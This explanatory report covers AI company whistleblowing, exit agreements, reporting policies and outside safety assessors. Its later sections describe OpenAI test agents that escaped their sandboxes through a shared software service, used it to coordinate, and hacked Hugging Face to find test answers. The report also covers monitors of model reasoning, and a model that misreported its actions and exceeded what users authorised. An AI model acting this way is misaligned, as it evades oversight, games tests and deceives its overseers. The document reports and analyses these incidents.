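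### Awards and complaints

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and its rules forbid companies to use agreements that stop staff from contacting it. *Call on AI Companies* reports that about three quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally.

The share of SEC whistleblower award recipients who first reported internally does not measure how well internal channels work. In one hypothetical case, 1,000 employees warn their employers, who fix 900 of the problems. The other 100 employees go to the SEC, along with 33 who had not reported internally. If every tip is equally likely to earn an award, about 75% of recipients will have reported internally first. In a second case, employers fix only 100 of the 1,000 problems, and 900 employees go to the SEC along with 300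 who had not reported internally. The share is again 75%, even though the success rate of internal reporting is 10% instead of 90%.

The SEC enforces securities law, which covers few of the dangers that worry AI risk analysts. It might take up Lena's complaint about the unread mailbox if her company had told investors that staff watched the alerts around the clock. Otherwise the complaint would probably belong with another agency. An official counting AI complaints would therefore have to collect them from several agencies and separate warnings about dangerous models from complaints about exaggerated advertising, since both could be labeled "AI".

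AIWI's list of insiders who went public or spoke to journalists about frontier AI companies contains 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. Fear of retaliation could explain this. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI companies and so found more sources. The numbers are small, and an anonymous source who spoke to two newspapers could be counted twice. The list also leaves out anyone who reported a problem only to a manager or a regulator.

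### What a low count can mean

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems its staff notice and what share of them they report. If staff at one company notice 10 problems and report 90% of them, while frightened staff at another notice 90 and report 10%, both companies receive 9 reports. A board that saw only the reports could not tell the companies apart, even though staff at the second noticed nine times as many problems.

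The board needs a second source of information. It could use a confidential survey to ask staff whether they had seen a problem and whether they had reported it. It could also pay independent auditors to look for problems without seeing the hotline reports. If the auditors found 20 problems and staff had already reported 4 of them, that would suggest staff report about 20% of problems. Nine reports would then suggest about 45 problems in total.

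Because this estimate is based on only 20 problems, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Auditors may also find the same obvious problems that staff are most likely to report. In that case, the estimated reporting rate would be too high, and the true number of problems would be more than 45.

The same method can show whether a rising number of reports means that a company has become more dangerous. Suppose that a year later the company receives 18 reports, and staff have already reported 8 of the 20 problems the auditors find. The estimated total is still 45, which suggests that the company is no more dangerous than before and that its staff have become twice as willing to report problems.

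## What company contracts and reporting policies say

Staff may report only a small share of the problems they notice because of contracts they have signed, or because they don't trust their employer's reporting channels. Outsiders can rarely check either explanation, since AI companies publish few of their contracts and reporting policies. They can read OpenAI's exit papers because a former employee refused to sign them and journalists then obtained copies.

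### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement provisions. The non-disparagement provision barred them from criticising the company, even with public facts. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that this ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

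One exit letter published by Vox gave the employee 60 days to sign or lose their shares. In two cases, employees had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a reminder that not signing could affect their equity.

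Employees saw these terms only when they left, and the secrecy clause barred those who signed from warning their colleagues. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* suggests that the threat to equity had been common in OpenAI's exit papers since 2017.

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he focused on forecasting. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that this equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal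 its secrets.

In the earlier formula for when an employee will speak, Kokotajlo's chance of retaliation (r) was close to 100%, and his loss (L) was most of what his family owned. Few people would accept that loss. But OpenAI could keep the arrangement secret only while everyone signed, because anyone who refused was free to describe it.

Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known the papers threatened to do so.

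Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested otherwise, because Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read every clause. In a court declaration described by Fortune (2025), a former employee accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known. People who thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission submitted the declaration as part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

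On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to drop them from its standard exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees.

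AIWI counts only five former employees who publicly confirmed their release, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. The estimate comes from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. The post compares these confirmations to the notices of internet companies that are not allowed to reveal a secret warrant for user data. The companies state that they have never received such a warrant, and delete the statement if they receive one. Similarly, if former employees announced that they were free to speak, readers could wonder whether those who did not were still bound.

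That inference would be weak, because most of the 500 may have had nothing to say. Some may also have misunderstood the release. One former employee wrote in a comment on the post that he had asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission before mentioning the old agreement. He said he would otherwise have hesitated to reveal his release. The email he had received said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which a cautious reader could take as a statement of the company's present plans and not as a cancellation.

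Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the agreements people signed on joining had also threatened their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who revealed a broken safety commitment could have lost their shares under that clause without seeing an exit agreement.

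Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After this became public in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that it would not enforce existing ones and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

### How share sales give a company leverage

A private company can put pressure on shareholders by controlling when they can sell their shares. An employee of a listed company can sell vested shares on the stock market on any trading day. Private companies have no such market, so their employees usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell shares to approved buyers. The company chooses the date and decides who may take part. A former employee it excludes keeps the shares but can't sell them.

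OpenAI told at least one departing employee that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed an exit agreement. He had declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, and the company then sent him this version, without the earlier threat to cancel his shares. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI full discretion over who could take part in tender offers. Altman's statement that the company had never clawed back vested equity could therefore be true while a former employee still risked being unable to sell it. When Vox asked about this, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

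Suppose Lena, the hypothetical evaluator, owns $2 million in vested shares and fears that her company will retaliate by excluding her from tender offers until it lists on the stock market, perhaps in three years. The price could fall before then, and she wants to buy a house. If she would accept $1.3 million today for the shares she can't sell, exclusion would cost her $700,000. At a 20% chance of retaliation, the expected cost is $140,000, still well above the $50,000 she expects to gain by speaking. A contract that only barred the company from cancelling her shares would not remove this threat.

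A stock-market listing would weaken a company's hold over former employees who own its shares. Anthropic filed to go public on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI confidentially filed its own paperwork about a week later (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Once a company's shares trade publicly, former employees no longer need its permission to find a buyer, although it may restrict sales for some months after the listing. The company could still threaten to withhold shares that an employee has not yet earned. A listing also would not help staff at AI companies that remain private.

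### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Kokotajlo helped organise. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

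The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to accept four principles. First, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits. Second, it would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. Third, it would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

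OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle in May. On anonymity, its spokesperson pointed to the Integrity Line, which had existed since April. Employees can use the line without giving a name, but their reports go to the company, and the signers wanted reports to reach regulators and outside experts as well. They also wanted proof of anonymity, because a promise does little to reassure an employee who thinks the company could trace a call.

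The last principle is the most demanding for a company. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not define when a process has failed. If OpenAI's rules applied to Lena and the Compliance team closed her case because an executive had knowingly accepted the risk, she could say that the process had failed, while the executive could reply that it had worked and she had lost the argument. Someone independent would have to decide who was right, or any employee could publish secrets after any refusal.

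Five of the 13 signers still worked at the companies, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Six of the eight former employees gave theirs. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people with a job to lose are more careful. Nanda has stayed at Google DeepMind since signing and leads a research team there.

### The complaint to the SEC and Rule 21F-17

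In a letter made public in July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees. The lawyer alleged that the agreements stopped employees from telling the SEC about securities law violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had recently filed.

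The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about possible securities violations. According to Whistleblower Network News, the rule also covers privately held companies, so OpenAI's lack of listed shares did not exempt it. Most protections help employees only after their employer has punished them. Under Rule 21F-17, however, imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation, and the SEC can penalise the company even if nobody ever tried to report anything, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains.

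Nobody has announced any SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint, but the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this does not show that it rejected the complaint. Five senators responded by writing to Altman in July. Senator Chuck Grassley also responded, writing on 1 August that OpenAI's agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures", in a letter published by his office (2024). He asked for details of any SEC investigation and for the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities.

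The rule's deterrent effect depends on how strictly the SEC enforces it. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker settled a case for $148,000, far below many earlier penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The SEC gave Foot Locker credit for cooperating and fixing the problem promptly, so the small fine does not prove that the agency has become lenient. Still, $148,000 is less than a tenth of the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose, and it would be a negligible expense for a large AI company.

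The rule is also narrow. A company can largely satisfy it by adding a sentence that allows reports to the SEC, while keeping a ban on speaking to journalists or outside researchers. The rule would rarely help someone like Lena, whose concern has no clear link to securities law.

### Why an unenforceable agreement still silences people

Courts may refuse to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting a danger. But the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. According to a summary by Sayidali and colleagues, the reason it gave is that employees don't know this.

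Bullock and Arnold (2025) also note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a person who expects to win it, because a legal defence costs money.

The two reasons call for different remedies. Suppose Lena wants to tell a regulator about the monitor, and only her NDA is holding her back. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will sue. Defending herself would cost $300,000 even if she won, so the risk adds $30,000 to the $10,000 she already counts for effort. She would still speak, because she expects to gain $50,000. But if she wrongly believes that a court would be 50% likely to order her to pay $2 million if the company sued, her expected cost rises by another $100,000 and she keeps quiet. A short talk from a lawyer would be enough to correct that belief and change her mind.

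If she instead thinks the chance of a lawsuit is 20%, the expected cost of her defence alone is $60,000, so she stays silent even though she knows the law perfectly. Legal advice can't help her, but a fund that paid her defence costs could, and so could a penalty large enough to stop companies from writing such agreements. The figures are invented, but they show why a company might keep a clause that its lawyers expect to lose in court.

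OpenAI's promise in May 2024 changed its own practice but not the law. Bullock and Arnold note that any frontier AI company, including OpenAI, could propose equally broad terms again.

### What companies may reasonably keep secret

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor years of work, and Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give such secrets to rivals with impunity. The Right to Warn signers also accepted that employees who speak to the public must protect trade secrets.

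William Saunders, one of the signers, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. By trade secrets he means information that another organisation could use to replicate a system, weakening the company's competitive position. Confidential information is a much larger category that includes anything the company has not made public, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no competitive advantage.

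Under these definitions, the fact that nobody at Lena's company reads the alerts at night is confidential but not a trade secret, because no competitor could use it to build a better model. The monitoring logs might contain trade secrets, because they record what an unreleased model did and how. Lena could tell a journalist about the unread alerts without harming the company's competitive position, and show the logs only to a regulator.

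However, the unread mailbox could interest an attacker. A company can reasonably ask staff to keep a safety failure like that confidential until it is fixed, provided the company does fix it.

None of these reasons supports OpenAI's former lifelong ban on criticism. An NDA already protected its secrets, and the non-disparagement terms also barred former employees from criticizing the company, even when they were giving opinions or citing public facts. A company may have a fair reason to want such a ban when it settles a dispute, especially if the ban applies to both sides and the employee receives something extra for signing. OpenAI offered departing employees nothing extra, only the shares they had already earned.

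### Reporting policies at six companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all say they have internal channels for raising concerns and protect the people who use them, according to *Call on AI Companies*. When AIWI launched the campaign described in that post in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy.

The table shows the position in January 2026. Its last column gives companies' scores from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index on whether they have made clear that their NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. AIWI's summary of the results gives no score for Microsoft.

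| Company | Full reporting policy public? | Score for its agreements, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 7 (for Google) |
| Microsoft | No | |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |

A zero means that a company has disclosed no such protection, and its contracts could be better or worse than the score suggests. A company can also do well on one measure in the table and poorly on the other. Anthropic had made the clearest public statement about its agreements, but OpenAI was the only company whose full reporting procedure outsiders could read.

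OpenAI's policy gives employees the channels described in Lena's case, including an anonymous one, though AIWI found no way to appeal to the board. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Managers should pass on unresolved concerns "promptly", which is harder for an employee to enforce than a fixed deadline such as ten days.

AIWI also found that the protection from retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. The policy does not clearly separate the people who handle concerns from the legal department, human resources and the executives whose decisions an employee may be complaining about. It also does not rule out attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. If company lawyers investigated Lena's report and she later sued over her dismissal, OpenAI's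 rules would not guarantee her access to their findings.

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the other five companies. Most of them probably have an anonymous reporting channel, since California now requires large frontier developers to provide one, but the public can't see whether there is a deadline for a response or a way to reach the board. A job candidate with offers from Meta and xAI therefore can't compare their whistleblower protections.

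AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy should be easy because it contains procedures and legal guarantees, and no trade secrets. Industrial companies such as ASML and Tata Steel already publish theirs. AIWI also says that several AI companies' policies probably violate the EU's whistleblowing directive, but it has not published its evidence. A company that suspected a violation would have a reason to keep its policy private, but it might also be slow to publish for other reasons, such as a policy that differs from country to country.

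### A written policy and one that works

AIWI distinguishes two levels of transparency. At Level 1, a company publishes its policy, including who may report, what they may report, to whom, and how long an investigation takes. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of results, such as how many reports it received, what happened to them, how many people complained of retaliation, and whether staff know about and trust the system. In July 2025, none of the major AI companies published Level 2 data.

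A company's reporting policy can read well even if the system behind it works badly. AIWI gives the example of reports that go straight to the managers involved in the misconduct, who then intimidate the person who complained. Reports may also go to human resources staff who normally deal with harassment and expenses, and who may not understand an evaluator's description of how a model evades its monitor.

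Level 2 could make people who report concerns identifiable in small groups. If a company with 60 safety staff announced that it had received two reports about model monitoring and rejected one, colleagues might guess who had made them. The company could reduce that risk by combining figures for several years or several kinds of report. Without data on reports and their outcomes, even OpenAI's employees can't tell how often a concern like Lena's leads to a change.

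A company's safety framework, its published plan for handling severe risks, also matters because staff who raise concerns need a rule to point to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing things that at least one other company already did.

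Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. This wording makes it hard for an employee to show that the company has broken a commitment. Lena could report a breach if her company's framework required someone to watch the alerts at all hours. Because it requires only "appropriate" monitoring, the company can treat her report as a disagreement about judgement.

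Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had people whose job is to challenge the decision-makers. The median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Without such people, an employee who fails to persuade a product manager may have to appeal to somebody who also wants the product released.

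These scores measure the companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents, and that they assessed whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A small company with a vague framework might have a chief executive who listens to every evaluator, but its staff would lose that protection if the chief executive left or changed their mind.

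### Outside assessors as another route

An employee who distrusts the company's own channels may be able to speak to a third-party assessor that the company has invited in. The conversation is then part of the job, so the company would find it harder to treat it as a leak. An assessor who can look around may also find the problem without being told. For example, an assessor with access to the alert system could notice that nobody opens Lena's mailbox at night, and the company would have no reason to suspect that she had told anyone.

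In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes the terms. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except for some categories that it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures, the internal designs of its models.

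The instruction to share matters as much as the access. With it, a nervous employee knows they are expected to talk to METR and is less likely to be accused of disloyalty later. The exception for architectures is understandable, since these designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, but some dangers come from the architecture itself. Several OpenAI researchers worried that new designs would let models reason without writing down steps that people can read, which would make the models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could perhaps tell METR that monitoring was about to get harder, but not explain exactly why.

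OpenAI also let two outside safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the summer's hack of the software company Hugging Face, KJZZ reported. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the non-profits should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from them, while the researcher Tomek Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

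On 12 September Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators. In October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Readers of the published version can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. METR is open about the redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing. OpenAI could also let METR state whether the missing parts would change its conclusions, or let an independent person approve each deletion. Otherwise, an employee who gives METR a warning can't be sure that it will reach anyone else outside the company.

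Companies also need clear rules on how staff may talk to outside assessors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues in a dispute that partly concerned their contact with outside researchers. Korbak has since called for companies to set out how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI said that month that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. If those contracts do not cover what staff may tell the assessors, and through which channel, careful employees may tell them nothing.

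Assessors depend on the company for access, and those without a contract are the most vulnerable to losing it. Sayidali and colleagues describe independent researchers who test models through ordinary accounts, under terms of service that let the company suspend them. A company may fairly suspend someone who breaks its rules, but it could also use those rules against a researcher whose findings it disliked. The researcher would then lose the access needed to show that the findings were right.

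## Warnings and resignations at AI companies

Lena's story is invented, but two OpenAI employees gave a similar warning months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The New York Times saw their emails and described them in an article that DT Next republished.

### The emails at OpenAI

The employees told top executives they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

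The Times does not name the employees or the executives, or list the measures the employees wanted. It reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, but does not say that either received the emails. Two employees said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted too slowly each time.

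OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His published reply does not address the emails directly. Reporters read the emails, so the exchange is well documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

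### The signs before the break-in

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent (a copy of a model that can use a computer) worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. The agents found that they could leave each other notes in a shared service for installing software, and later that they could reach the internet through it. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

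The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier occasions when staff saw part of the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
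| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | They began stopping the tests, six days after the break-in |

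OpenAI failed in at least two separate ways. Executives rejected a general warning about monitoring, and specific observations did not reach the people who could have understood their importance. The May team may never have considered its observations a warning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it handled and escalated early signs poorly, and says some of them should have led to an earlier response.

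### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI's own account supports the employees' main complaint. The company already had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

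That estimate may overstate how effective monitoring is. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about the incident, so the version it had when the employees wrote might have missed more.

Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI staff received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. In August, OpenAI announced tighter rules, under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, after the change, another model in training got onto the internet. The monitors flagged it after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

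To use invented numbers, if a monitor had an 80% chance of flagging the July agents in time, and on-call staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test when it did, monitoring would have had a 40% chance of preventing the break-in. If a firm rule raised the staff's chance of stopping the test to 90%, the chance of preventing the break-in would rise to 72%. The employees' request could therefore have been sensible but insufficient.

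Even stopping the test might only have delayed the break-in. After the repairs of 5 July, the agents took one day to find another way onto the internet. To prevent the break-in, staff would have had to work out what the agents were doing before restarting anything.

Earlier monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved in the break-in. If staff had noticed this in May and corrected the training, the July agents might have been less likely to attempt the break-in.

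The executives did not need proof that monitoring would work before extending the company's existing monitors to the tests. This would have taken computing power and some staff time, but it was less burdensome than delaying the launch. After the break-in, OpenAI paused training on its latest models and accepted what it calls significant costs and delays. The trade-off is easier to see in hindsight, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other requests the same executives had to weigh that month.

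### Three earlier warnings

In March 2023, shortly before Google released Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, two employees who reviewed the company's AI products recommended against the release in a written risk assessment. They thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported the next month, citing people familiar with the matter, that their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said it was not up to the reviewers to decide whether to launch Bard, because it was an experiment.

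Google released Bard that month and labelled it an experiment. Accounts of the editing differ, but the final version did not reveal that two reviewers had wanted to stop the launch.

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that he could bypass the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. Jones then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, and later said that Microsoft's lawyers had told him to delete it. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and to warn users in the meantime.

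Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, write that Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes. They don't mention that, within days of Jones's letters becoming public, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns through its own procedures, which Jones had used for three months with less effect than a few days of publicity.

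Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it.

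Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. With Leike's resignation, OpenAI lost one of its best-placed internal critics, as Hirschman's theory of exit and voice would predict, though he joined Anthropic within weeks to continue similar research.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His public warning concerned the whole race to build superintelligent AI, not a particular model or a decision by his manager.

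Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon was more hopeful about cooperation, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American AI companies to agree on a slower pace.

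Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Most employees in the earlier examples feared that their employer would take something from them if they spoke, but Coxon gave up his unvested shares before he posted anything.

Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Two current Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand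 Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more worried.

The posts drew more than 100 million views within days. They also united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support.

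It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei had raised similar concerns before, as Sanger and Volz note, and the Hugging Face attack and the employees' petition for a slower pace had already put the subject in the news. Coxon's resignation and clear accusation may have prompted politicians to say what they were already inclined to say. Representative Ted Lieu called the posts "exhibit number 739" in the case for a bill he supported.

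On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. He said he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which Coxon thought might help in the short term but could not replace a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it might subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

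The speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to estimate the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could control the models. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's standard is demanding, and OpenAI's tests in July fell short of it.

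Coxon's critics mostly questioned motives. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Fox News that the warnings were a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Other sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he attacked both companies, gave up his shares and said he was leaving the industry.

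Coxon's sincerity does not make him right about extinction. In three years at the two companies, he learned firsthand what his colleagues believed and how they made decisions, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of his account. But pretraining research does not show whether a future system will escape human control. On that question, Coxon relied on arguments that outsiders can assess as well as he can, and many experts reject them.

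### Warnings that OpenAI heeded

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, it paused more of its work on models, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

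On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

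The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release it. But persistence had contributed to the problems in July, when agents kept looking for ways around tasks they could not solve.

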